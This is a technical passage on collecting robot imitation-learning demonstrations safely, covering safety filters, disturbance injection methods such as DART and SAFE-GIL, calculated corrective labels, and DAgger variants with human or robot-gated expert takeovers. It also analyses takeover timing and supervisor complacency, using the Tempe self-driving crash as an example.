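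For that situation, Huang and colleagues changed the demonstrations. They tested two vision-language-action models, policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. Each had to put a sponge into a basket and close a drawer with an obstacle in the way. All policies trained on the same 50 direct demonstrations, plus 150 more that differed between policies. Each figure below comes from 20 runs on a real robot arm.

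| Additional demonstrations | Filter at run time | Finished without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | No | 0% |
| Direct path | Yes | 5% to 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle present | Yes | 65% to 75% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 75% to 90% |

The third row is the most useful for hazardous work. The demonstrators took curved paths, or paths offset to the left or right, through empty space, so they never had to approach an obstacle. This variation alone taught the policies to finish the task from wherever the filter left them, but they still needed the filter to be safe. None of them collided while it was running, whereas one model trained on the varied paths and run without it avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones.

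Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, also kept obstacles out of the recordings. An operator demonstrated putting a banana into a bowl 430 times by remote control, and the filter was active only when the trained policy ran among obstacles. To compute h, software uses camera and laser-scanner data to mark which small cubes of space are occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. This lets the filter protect the whole arm around objects of any shape.

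On a set of simulated tasks with added obstacles, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The share that also completed the task rose from 18.3% to 52.1%. Part of the improvement came from treating the object in the gripper as part of the robot. When the filter ignored that object, only 76.7% of runs avoided collisions. A surgical filter would likewise have to treat a needle or clip as part of the instrument holding it.

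Collisions in 8.8% of runs are still far too many for work on a patient or a live switchboard. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's handling of contact.

### When the filter is wrong

The control-barrier condition guarantees safety only if h describes the real hazard, the measurements are current and the machine follows the command. Any of these assumptions can fail during recording.

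The scene model can be out of date. When Liu and colleagues turned the simulated button panel by 5° without updating the model, the finger missed the button. The miss was harmless, but the same error could expose the wrong switch. At a distance of half a metre, a 5° error displaces a point by 4.4 cm, almost the entire 5 cm margin. The operator can also select the wrong target, which removes the constraint around a switch that needs it.

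When position readings are delayed, the tool is closer than the filter calculates. Suppose the readings are a tenth of a second old and the expert approaches at 0.30 m/s. With α = 17.5 per second, the tool is already 1.3 cm inside the margin when the filter starts to slow it, and it comes to rest about 2 cm inside. With α = 2, the filter starts slowing it much earlier and the tool stays outside the margin. A slow network connection to the operator matters less, as long as the filter runs on the robot's side of it. Detailed scene models add more delay. On Wilkinson and colleagues' computer, updating a 1 cm grid of the whole workspace took 262 ms, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 26 cm. Using the fine grid only around the task and a 3 cm grid elsewhere reduced the time to 8.5 ms.

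The machine may not follow its commands exactly. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, simulated a humanoid whose limbs were 20% heavier than its control software assumed, and gave it hand movements that would hit its own torso. An ordinary barrier filter left about half of the collisions. They then made the condition stricter:

∇h(x)·u ≥ −αh(x) + (1/ε)‖∇h(x)‖²

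For the tool in the first example, this lowers the permitted approach speed from αh to αh − 1/ε. Suppose the arm always moves towards the object 0.04 m/s faster than commanded, and α = 2. Under the ordinary condition, the tool settles 2 cm inside the margin. With the lower limit and 1/ε = 0.05 m/s, it settles half a centimetre outside.

The extra term works only if ε is small enough for the actual error. On the real robot, an operator moved paper cups past an obstacle by remote control. With ε = 30, h stayed at or above zero in all four approaches, but with ε = 50 it fell below zero in all three, by up to 8 cm. The software modelled the hand and the obstacle as oversized spheres, so a negative h didn't necessarily mean contact. Still, the only way to discover that 50 was too large was to try it, so a team should tune ε with a harmless obstacle before an expert records anything near a real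 hazard.

Finally, there may be no permitted command, for example when two constraints conflict. Engineers can relax one of them, but Lee and colleagues note that this generally removes the guarantee of safety. Liu and colleagues' arm holds still instead, and it could not end the 61-second freeze automatically. Holding still is reasonable in front of a wall-mounted switch, but breathing can move a patient's tissue into a stationary instrument. A filter used inside a patient therefore needs a retreat that the team has already tested.

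## Adding disturbances to record recoveries

A safety filter keeps demonstrations away from danger, so the recordings still contain few recoveries. A team can record more recoveries by pushing the machine slightly off course during a demonstration and letting the expert bring it back. The pushes can be random or directed toward danger, and some methods produce similar data without pushing the real machine.

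### What one push adds

In the earlier example, the tool's offset from a line grows by a fifth at each step unless someone corrects it. The expert held the offset at zero, so the recordings did not show how to correct an offset. If the software adds 1 mm to one of the expert's commands, the tool is 1 mm off the line at the next step, and an expert who follows the rule u = −0.3x commands −0.3 mm. That one example gives the learner the size of the correction.

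The data should contain the expert's command without the push. If the expert commands −0.3 mm and the next push is +0.5 mm, the machine executes −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2 mm, which moves the tool further from the line. The same rule applies to larger disturbances. *ARSTAG* (2026) describes a system that displaces a simulated robot's arm or makes its grasp fail. The training data include only what the expert, a control program, does after the disturbance, and only if the expert then succeeds.

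### Matching the pushes to the learner's mistakes

The best-known early method is DART, short for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, wanted to lead the expert into the states that the learner would later reach by mistake. The difficulty is that nobody knows the final policy's mistakes until training ends. DART therefore works in rounds. The team records some demonstrations, trains a policy on them and compares its actions with the expert's in the recorded states. In the next round, the software draws the pushes from a bell curve with the covariance

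Σ = average of (u_learner − u_expert)(u_learner − u_expert)ᵀ

scaled to the error that the team expects from the final policy. If the learner's errors are mostly sideways, so are the pushes. The comparison uses stored data, so the learner never controls the machine during collection.

On a simulated humanoid, the disturbances reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during demonstrations. The half-trained policies that DAgger ran to collect data received over 80% less reward than the expert.

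Laskey and colleagues also asked four people to teach a real robot to push household items aside and clear a path to a bottle of mustard. Each person gave ten ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions. Policies trained without disturbances succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 79% when disturbances were scaled to three times the learner's measured squared error and 72% when they were scaled to six times. The researchers suggest that the larger disturbances may have been too much for the demonstrators to handle. Their theory assumes that the expert acts the same way with or without disturbances, which they acknowledge may not hold for people.

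### Random pushes and a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues showed that the pushes don't have to match the learner's mistakes. Their procedure is simpler:

1. Choose a push size σ and a share α of the runs to leave undisturbed.
2. Record the undisturbed runs as usual.
3. In the other runs, let the expert choose an action u at each step, and have the machine execute u + σz, where z is a random push of length 1 or less.
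4. Store the state and u, without the push.
5. Train one policy on all the runs with behaviour cloning.

Their Theorem 2 covers the case in which half the runs are undisturbed. For a task of H steps,

run error ≤ K · (H/σ²) · copying error

The run error is the expected squared gap between the learner's and the expert's states and actions, summed over the task and capped at 1 per step. The copying error is the squared gap between the learner's and the expert's actions in the recorded mixture of runs. K depends on the system and the policies but not on H.

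The system may be unstable by itself, as long as it is exponentially stable under the expert's control. The system and the policies must also respond smoothly, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. Without disturbances, the error on such systems can grow exponentially with H.

Because the bound contains σ², smaller pushes require more data. If the copying error is inversely proportional to the number of recordings, halving the push requires four times as many runs to keep the same bound, and every extra run adds risk. Zhang and colleagues also show that, under a further condition on how the errors are distributed, the push size matters less once the copying error is small.

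The pushes don't have to move the system in every direction, because they enter through its commands, as a learner's mistakes do. They therefore produce the most examples in the directions where the system amplifies mistakes most.

The undisturbed runs are necessary because the pushes shift the data away from the path that the learner should follow. For any push size, Zhang and colleagues construct two smooth experts that a single undisturbed run would tell apart. A learner that sees only n disturbed runs has a run error of at least about c²σ⁴, where c limits how sharply the expert's rule can curve. The probability of this is at least

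1 − n·exp(−√m)

where m is the number of separate commands the machine takes at each step. For an arm with seven joints, this reaches zero at 15 runs, so in this simplified form the result is mainly about machines with many joints. Recording some runs without pushes avoids the extra error, which allows the team to use larger pushes in the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with trained control programs as the experts. On HalfCheetah, a running robot with six commands between −1 and 1, large enough random pushes did about as well as DAgger and DART. On a humanoid, random pushes were more reliable than either. DAgger could be hurt by poor runs from its half-trained policies, and DART by fitting its pushes too aggressively to the learner's errors. At σ = 1, which changed each HalfCheetah command by about 0.4, training on the executed actions, which included the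 pushes, failed badly, while training on the expert's own actions improved the policy. The share of undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

Laskey and colleagues had found that plain random noise did badly on the same kinds of robot. The size of the noise probably explains much of the disagreement. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for every command, so with six commands a typical push was about 2.4 long. In the other study, no push at σ = 1 could be longer than 1. In addition, nearly all the runs in the earlier comparison were disturbed.

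### How large a push is safe

The definition of exponential stability that Zhang and colleagues use also gives a limit on the push. Compare two runs from the same starting point, one of them with pushes of size σ or less. The effect of each push fades by a factor ρ at every step, so the gap between the runs is at most

C(σ + ρσ + ρ²σ + …) = Cσ/(1 − ρ)

With C = 2 and ρ = 0.8, the machine can stray at most 2σ/0.2 = 10σ from its undisturbed path. If that path stays at least 5 cm from the limit, σ must be below 0.5 cm. The 5 cm must be in addition to the allowance for sensor error and delay, because the pushes may use all 5 cm.

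This is a worst case, in which every push points the same way. Random pushes mostly cancel out. For the tool with a correction of 0.3, each step under the expert's control multiplies the offset by 0.9, so C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and the bound is again 10σ. If each push is equally likely to take any value between −σ and σ, the typical offset is only about 1.3σ. With σ = 0.5 cm, the tool usually stays within a centimetre or so of the line, although the bound allows 5 cm.

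The larger problem is that nobody knows C and ρ for a human expert. If the team assumes ρ = 0.8, the possible deviation doubles to 10 cm if the true value is 0.9 and reaches 20 cm if it is 0.95. The definition also assumes the expert follows one fixed rule based on the present state, but a person reacts late, tires, anticipates the next push and sometimes over-corrects. If the tool's expert takes five steps to react, a 1 mm offset grows to 2.5 mm before the correction begins.

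A team can estimate the two constants on a substitute by giving each demonstrator small pushes and measuring how far the machine strays and how quickly it returns. It should use the slowest responses, not the average, and start with a σ well below the calculated limit. The estimate still holds only for the push sizes the team tested. A filter that checks the command after the software adds the push gives some protection if the estimate is wrong.

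### Pushing towards danger

A random push usually leads somewhere harmless. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the most dangerous push, as does the later method by Qiu and colleagues described earlier. Both use V(x), the closest approach to failure, as in the previous section, but here V also assumes that an opponent pushes the machine as harmfully as it can, within a limit d. At each step, the software picks the push that lowers V fastest. It draws d at random between zero and a maximum, because always pushing at full strength could bring the machine too close to failure.

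Ciftci and colleagues calculated V on a grid, which took about 17 seconds for a robot described by three numbers but becomes impractical beyond five or six. MPC-SafeGIL, a version by Qiu and colleagues, does not use a grid. At each step, it simulates 500 or 1,000 random command sequences, averages the safest few and pushes in the opposite direction, so if the safest move is to turn left, it pushes right. Qiu and colleagues compared these pushes with the grid's in 100,000 states of the three-number robot and found a mean squared error of 0.19. If both methods always pushed at the full 0.5 radians per second, that error means they chose opposite directions in about 19% of the states.

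In the main simulation, a four-legged robot had to walk past obstacles to a goal. The expert was a planning program, and the pushes could be up to 70% of the largest command. Qiu and colleagues trained policies from ten random seeds and tested each in 20 runs. After 80 demonstrations, about 25% of the runs ended in a collision, fewer than with ordinary behaviour cloning. Random noise improved neither safety nor success, but DART helped somewhat.

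This is consistent with the guarantee for random pushes, which limits how far the learner strays from the expert's path once it copies well. The number of collisions depends on what the learner does near an obstacle after it has strayed. Random pushes did help a simulated racing car. On a track that was not in the training data, the car travelled 68 m on average when trained on demonstrations with dangerous pushes, 43 to 49 m with random pushes and 26 m without pushes.

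The results on real hardware come from small quadrotors. Qiu and colleagues recorded all their demonstrations in simulation, where their trained policy flew safely from 73 of 100 starting points, compared with 41 for behaviour cloning. On the real quadrotor, their policy completed nine of 12 runs, while behaviour cloning completed three. The behaviour cloning policy backed away from an obstacle correctly, but then kept flying backwards even when the way ahead was clear, because its training data contained few examples of backward flight.

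Of these tests, only the one by Ciftci and colleagues had a person in control. A pilot flew a real quadrotor with a game controller while the software pushed it towards obstacles. They collected five demonstrations in two obstacle layouts, then tested each policy five times in each of four layouts. The behaviour cloning policy crashed in 11 of its 20 runs, while the policy trained with pushes did not crash in any. That result is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

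### Whether to steer an expert towards failure

The obvious objection to adding disturbances is that they make the demonstration more dangerous in order to make the learner safer. Small pushes would weaken this objection, but in these experiments the large ones produced most of the benefit. The table shows how often policies failed in simulation. The figure in brackets is the largest push as a share of the largest command.

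| Task | Small pushes | Medium pushes | Large pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot hits an obstacle | 19% (20%) | 11% (40%) | 7% (60%) |
| Aircraft leaves the runway | 66% (10%) | 63% (30%) | 11% (50%) |
| Four-legged robot hits an obstacle | 37% (30%) | 34% (50%) | 19% (70%) |

Ciftci and colleagues recommend pushes of 20% to 30% as the best balance between safety and performance, but at 30% the aircraft still left the runway in most runs. Larger pushes also made the policies worse at the task itself. At 50%, in runs where the aircraft stayed on the runway, it strayed further from the centre line.

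The car that needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s needs 50 m if a push can cancel half of its braking. At that speed, a driver 40 m from an obstacle can normally stop before reaching it, but with the push the state is unrecoverable. The software could switch the push off in time, but only if its model of the car is right and it allows for the driver's reaction time. A one-second reaction adds 20 m at 20 m/s.

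Ciftci and colleagues note that the expert may fail to recover from very strong pushes, and propose using a safety filter as a last resort during collection. Qiu and colleagues warn that pushes beyond a certain size can drive the robot into states it cannot recover from, which also makes the demonstrations less useful because there is no recovery to record.

Dangerous pushes are acceptable in a simulator and on any substitute where a failure damages only equipment, such as a small drone in an empty laboratory or an instrument working on tissue from a dead animal. They are not acceptable on a patient, a public road or a live switchboard. The push is not part of ordinary work there, so all of its risk counts against the risk budget. Small random pushes on real equipment are easier to justify if the machine is far from the hazard and the worst-case deviation is well within the free space, but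 even these are hard to justify on a patient.

### Shifting the camera instead of the car

Researchers working on self-driving cars met this problem early. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that collecting real examples of a car far from the centre of its lane would require unethical or potentially unsafe driving. Moving the camera instead can provide off-centre views while the car stays in the middle of the lane.

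*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a test car with three cameras behind the windscreen. The left camera's view is roughly what the central camera would see if the car had drifted to the left. The engineers paired that image with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds, although the driver never gave that command. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes the same technique in the later PilotNet system.

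With a side camera 0.95 m from the centre, a car driving straight needs a correction of arctan(0.95/10), or about 5.4°, to return to the original line over 10 m.

Software can create further views by warping the camera images, but without a 3D model of the scene it has to assume flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and anything else that stands up from the road. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) avoids the distortion by using a simulator, where an extra camera can be placed anywhere. The researchers shifted the camera by up to 1 m and turned it by up to 5°, and noted that the learner is trained to recover only from errors within that range. A shifted image also leaves out the car's momentum. A car that has really drifted is usually still moving sideways, and an image recorded while driving straight doesn't show the learner how to stop that movement.

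### Calculating the corrections

Software can also work out corrections from the recorded motion. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, first train a model f̂ that predicts how the state changes after each action. They then take a recorded state s\*, in which the expert took the action a\*, and look for a nearby state s from which the same action would lead to s\*:

s + f̂(s, a\*) = s\*

The pair (s, a\*) becomes a new training example for returning the learner to the expert's path. A second version changes the action slightly before solving for s.

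The examples are only as good as the model, which has no data at s. Ke and colleagues therefore assume that the system changes smoothly, so that a small change in the state has a limited effect on what happens next. The model's error at s is then at most

ε + (K₁ + K₂)‖s − s\*‖

where ε is its error on the recorded data and K₁ and K₂ limit how fast the real system and the model can change. The software throws away examples that are too far from the recording. On a simulated pendulum the bound was 0.065 and the average error 0.024. CCIL was the best of the methods compared on ten of 14 simulated tasks and performed about as well as behaviour cloning on the others.

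*Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (Deshpande, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a real robot arm that uses chopsticks. The success rate rose from 23% to 83% for picking up a 1 cm cube, from 58% to 72% for inserting a Lego gear, and from 17% to 48% for lifting a coin. The method helped most when there were few demonstrations. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the results don't show whether the method would work from camera images. Contact also breaks the assumption of smoothness. The researchers discard examples more readily where the model's predictions change fast, so the method may offer little help at the moment a blade meets tissue.

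A calculated correction cannot supply information that the recordings lack. In the tool's recordings, the offset and the action are always zero and nothing changes. A model that always predicts no change fits them perfectly, and with that model the equation gives s = s\*, which is not a new example. CCIL needs demonstrations with enough natural variation to show how the system responds. The same is probably true of *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), in which a model learns which observations and actions occur together in the demonstrations and generates new pairs.

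*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) combines calculated corrections with DART's idea of matching the noise to the learner. The expert gives clean demonstrations without interruption. Software then adds noise to the recorded states and generates paths from there back to the expert's path. The method doesn't remove the risk of letting the learner act, because it starts from recordings in which an expert takes over from the learner. The tests used a planning program in place of people.

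### Letting the robot explore where a person has marked it safe

In *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (Oh, Murooka and colleagues, 2025), the real robot moves, but only through space that a person has checked. The method, SART, needs one demonstration. The demonstrator then draws spheres around important points on the path in a 3D picture of the scene, making them large in open space and small near obstacles. The robot starts from the first point where the path leaves a sphere and moves to a random point on the sphere's surface. The software reverses this movement and adds the rest of the demonstration to the end. The resulting recording starts away from the path, returns to it and finishes the task, although nobody demonstrated the return.

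SART succeeded 82% of the time on average across four simulated tasks and two real ones, compared with 36% for behaviour cloning with the same number of recordings.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | SART |
|---|---|---|
| Peg into a hole (simulated) | 28% | 89% |
| Opening a door (simulated) | 58% | 88% |
| Opening a lid (simulated) | 31% | 83% |
| Picking up a toolbox (simulated) | 8% | 67% |
| Placing a bottle in a cup (real) | 67% | 80% |
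| Closing a lid (real) | 60% | 93% |

Collecting 30 recordings on the real robot took 5.4 minutes instead of 11.5, including less than one minute of human work. The direction of the added movements matters. When Oh and colleagues had the robot return to the centre of each sphere instead of a point further along the path, the policies learned to move backwards and often stalled.

Of the methods in this section that move real equipment, SART is the easiest to justify near a hazard, because a person approves the space before the robot enters it and the robot can move slowly. But the approval depends on the accuracy of the 3D picture, and it covers the end of the arm better than the elbow. Playing a movement backwards also works only if the system can retrace its path. An arm in free space can do this, but a car at speed or an instrument that has stretched or cut tissue cannot. Oh and colleagues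 say that SART does not handle contact, so a team could use it to teach a robot how to approach a switch or a duct, but not what to do when it touches one.

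## Letting the learner act while an expert can take over

Disturbances only imitate the learner's mistakes. To find its actual mistakes, a team has to let the learner act and have an expert supply the right action in the states it reaches. Where failure is intolerable, the expert also has to take control before the learner causes harm.

### DAgger and its error bound

In each round of DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner runs, the expert labels the states it reaches, and the engineer retrains the learner on all the data so far. Ross and colleagues begin with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations and, after the last round, keep the policy that does best on held-out data.

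The expert can share control with the learner. At each moment, the expert has control with probability β, and otherwise the learner does. The team lowers β from round to round, though Ross and colleagues found that setting it to zero after the first round often works best.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the policy never fell off. Policies from earlier rounds did fall, and each time the game put the kart back in the middle of the track.

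After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies a version of the earlier cHε bound:

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + cHε + a constant

Here, ε is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on the states from all the rounds. The bound is therefore useful only if some available policy can match the expert in those states. As before, c is small only if the expert can recover quickly from a wrong action. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which is generally not true for neural networks.

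The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to cH, and the learner controls the system in nearly all of them. The bound applies to the best finished policy and does not limit how often earlier policies fail while gathering data.

### Labelling without control

To label states during a run, the expert has to say what they would do while the machine does something else. This proved awkward when *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. The pilot moved a joystick, but the drone followed the learner. Pilots saw no response to their commands, so they tended to turn too hard. They also reacted late to the drone's movements, so the recorded correction lagged behind the image it belonged to.

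The researchers added a line to the camera image showing roughly where the pilot's command would have sent the drone. They also let pilots label the flight afterwards, from a replay at a third of the speed. The replay solved the labelling problem but couldn't prevent a crash, so the pilot could take over or force an emergency landing. Because of these interventions, the data lack the states closest to a crash. The researchers argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region. After three rounds indoors, the pilot no longer had to step in. In tests that included real forests, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 km.

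Sharing control by coin toss also makes control change hands often, about five times a second with β = 0.5 and ten decisions a second. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that a driver experiences this as a delay in the controls and may over-correct, which produces bad labels and can make the car unstable.

### When the expert decides

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, gives the expert long stretches of sole control. The action that reaches the machine is

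u = g(x)·u_expert + (1 − g(x))·π(x)

where g(x) is 1 if the expert judges the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. The expert takes over, brings the system back to a safe state and then returns control to the learner. Only the expert's actions during takeovers go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car in 2018. The car had to weave between stationary vehicles spaced about 30 m apart on a two-lane road. The road and the other vehicles were simulated, so a late takeover could not cause a collision with them. A safety driver sat in the car while another person, who could see the simulated road, made the corrections using a second steering wheel and pedals. All three methods started with the same policy, trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions, and then added at most 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds.

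| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The published rates imply that the first two policies each drove about a kilometre. If the third drove about as far, its clean record is weak evidence, because a policy averaging three collisions per kilometre would have a 5% chance of driving one kilometre without any. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited and treat the result as a reason for further tests.

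HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to estimate when the learner is likely to fail. The learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. The more the networks' actions differ, the higher the learner's "doubt". The software records the doubt at each takeover and sets a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 0.6 times per kilometre when it started with doubt below the threshold and 7.5 times when it started with doubt above it.

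The method still depends on a person noticing the danger. Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

### When the robot decides

The earliest of the robot-gated methods here is SafeDAgger, from Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A second neural network predicts whether the learner's action would differ too much from the expert's. The expert takes over when the network predicts that

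‖π(x) − u_expert(x)‖² > τ

where τ is a threshold chosen by the engineer. Only the states above the threshold need the expert's labels. Zhang and Cho tested the method in a racing simulator, with a control program as the expert. They compared only the steering, so the rule would not notice a learner that steered correctly but failed to brake.

A single threshold is also a poor fit for a road. Near a wall even a small steering difference can be dangerous, while in open space a large one may be harmless. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore let the learner act only if

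‖π(x) − u_expert(x)‖² ≤ τ and σ²(x) ≤ χ

where σ² is the variance of the ensemble's actions and χ is a second threshold. They reason that experts avoid danger, so an unfamiliar state is probably closer to failure. This is often true on a road but not in surgery, where every gallbladder removal brings scissors close to the bile duct. The first condition also needs the expert's action while the learner is in control, which brings back the problem of labelling without control.

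A rule with one threshold can switch back and forth rapidly when the learner is close to it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the expert as

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of expert actions)

where L is the time each switch takes, measured in actions. With L = 5, ten takeovers of two actions each cost 120 units because each takeover needs two switches. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 40. LazyDAgger hands control to the expert when the predicted difference exceeds an upper threshold, and returns it only when the actual difference falls below a lower one. When a real robot smoothed fabric, this reduced switches by 60% compared with SafeDAgger and raised the success rate by 60%.

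LazyDAgger assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for the expert, which is possible when folding cloth but not when driving in traffic. The method also adds random noise to the expert's actions during a takeover to produce more varied data. The team should turn the noise off near a hazard, because the expert has taken over to get out of danger.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, deal with familiar but difficult states, such as the moment when a robot threads a ring onto a peg. The expert takes over if

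novelty(x) > δ or risk(x) > κ

Novelty is the amount of disagreement among the ensemble's members. Risk is 1 minus the estimated probability that the learner will finish the task from its current state, with later success counting for less. Control returns to the learner when its action is close to the expert's and the risk is below a threshold lower than the one that triggers a takeover.

On the simulated ring task, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. On a surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for behaviour cloning. In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, which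 required people to watch all three robots at once.

The thresholds are based on the expert's availability. If the team allows requests for help in 1% of steps, the software sets each threshold so that 1% of past states exceed it. But if 5% of states need an expert, two such thresholds can catch at most two-fifths of them. The risk estimate covers failure to finish the task, which is different from harm. A ring jammed against its peg counts as high risk, while a robot about to finish the job by cutting the wrong duct might not. For hazardous work, the thresholds have to come from the hazard analysis, and the team then has to find enough experts to handle the resulting requests.

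A more recent method, from Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, draws a boundary around the expert's own runs. Before training, software calculates a "tube", a region for each moment of the task that should contain the expert's state with a chosen probability. If c is the centre of the tube at that moment, r its radius and A a matrix that describes its shape, the expert takes over when

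‖A(x − c)‖ > 0.8r

and hands back below 0.5r, to take one pair of thresholds that they tested. On a simulated pendulum, the average number of switches before the learner solved the task fell from 1,426 with LazyDAgger to 32. On a simulated four-legged robot it fell only from 242 to 187, and the final policy was slightly worse. A second set of counts in the paper differs a lot from these but also favours TubeDAgger.

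All the experts were control programs, and the settings require expert runs in batches of 512, which no surgeon could provide. The rule also depends on how far into the task the system is, so a surgeon who stops to check the anatomy could end up outside the tube. The failure set needs a separate check because the tube, which describes where experts go, doesn't show whether recovery is still possible.

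On real equipment, a team can combine these approaches. The expert should be able to take over at any time, the software should be able to request a takeover, and a safety filter should check every command from the expert or the software. Only the expert should return control to the learner, because meeting a threshold doesn't show that the expert considers the situation safe.

### The latest safe takeover

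Suppose a learner is driving a car that starts to drift sideways at v = 0.5 m/s, with d = 0.9 m between the car and the edge of the road. It will reach the edge in 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 s. The expert needs some of that time to recognise the drift and move the wheel, and the car needs some to stop moving sideways. If steering can slow the drift at a = 1 m/s², the expert has to be watching the road within

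d/v − v/(2a) − T = 1.8 − 0.25 − T seconds

where T is the time to detect the problem and react. The correction itself has to begin by 1.55 s, when the car is 12.5 cm from the edge. A later takeover is too late, however skilled the driver.

The NTSB timings given earlier imply that the operator in the Tempe crash took roughly one second to respond after she looked up, which gives one measurement of T. With T = 1 s, the expert in the example has 0.55 s to spare, so a one-second glance at a screen is too long. If software has to detect the drift first and takes 0.3 s, only 0.25 s remains for the expert to look up. Because the one-second figure comes from one person in one emergency, a team should measure its own experts' response times and plan for the slowest.

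Slowing the car from 20 m/s to 10 m/s more than quadruples the margin, from 0.55 s to about 2.5 s. A car pointing 1.4° off course drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s when travelling at 20 m/s, and at 0.25 m/s when travelling at 10 m/s.

Another way to gain time is to show the expert what the learner is about to do. A policy that plans several actions at once may carry out part of a bad movement before anyone can see that it is bad. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees the proposed motion overlaid on the real workspace and can take over before the robot moves. This suits a robot arm that can wait, but it is less suited to a moving car, which keeps going while the driver studies the preview.

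The takeover can also be dangerous. In remote control, if the operator's hand and the robot's are in different positions when control switches, the robot jumps to match the operator. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, cites evidence that this mismatch causes abrupt hand movements and worse performance afterwards. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) lets the person add small corrections while the policy stays in control, or take over fully for larger recoveries. Near a duct or a conductor, a jump could cause the injury that the takeover was meant to prevent, so the team should test the handover on a substitute first.

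### Why supervisors miss the moment

In Tempe, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 m away. An alert at that moment would have left the operator about four seconds to look up and start braking. But Smart Cities Dive reports that the software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian and "other", so it could not predict her path. Alerting the operator to every object the software couldn't classify might have produced so many false alarms that the operator would have learned to ignore them.

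The conditions also encouraged inattention. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second loop of an established test route. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, so the operator was the main remaining protection. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency or developed effective ways to control it.

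A better learner can be more dangerous to supervise because the supervisor becomes complacent. Suppose an early policy needs ten takeovers an hour and an alert supervisor misses one in 1,000, or one every 100 hours. A later policy needs only one takeover an hour, but the supervisor is now bored and misses one in 50, or one every 50 hours. Missed takeovers have become twice as frequent, although the learner makes a tenth as many mistakes.

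A team can measure how reliably a supervisor responds before an accident happens by staging hazards at unpredictable times while the real machine is in no danger, an approach suggested by Kelly and colleagues' simulated obstacles. If the supervisor responds in time to all 300 staged hazards, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate under those conditions is below 1%. The tests should continue throughout the project, because a supervisor's attention matters more late in a dull shift than on the first morning.

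### What the learner can take from a takeover

A takeover divides a rollout into three kinds of data. The learner's actions in the seconds before the takeover were probably bad, the expert's recovery is probably good, and the expert weakly approved of the rest by not intervening.

How much we can learn from a takeover, or from the lack of one, depends on how attentive the expert is. Suppose 5% of the learner's ten-second stretches contain a serious mistake, and the expert takes over in 80% of those and in 2% of the others. After a takeover, the probability that there was a serious mistake is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.019), or 68%. If the expert doesn't take over, the probability falls from 5% to 1.1%. With a distracted expert who catches only 20% of the mistakes, it falls only to 4.1%, so the lack of a takeover is almost no evidence that the learner avoided a serious mistake.

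The simplest way to use these differences is to give each example a weight wᵢ in the behaviour-cloning loss:

loss(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ‖π(xᵢ; θ) − uᵢ‖² / Σᵢ wᵢ

An engineer might use a weight of 0 for the seconds before a takeover and 1 for stretches without a takeover. Recoveries need a larger weight because they are rare. If 200 of 10,000 recorded steps are recovery, raising their weight from 1 to 50 increases their share of the total weight from 2% to about half.

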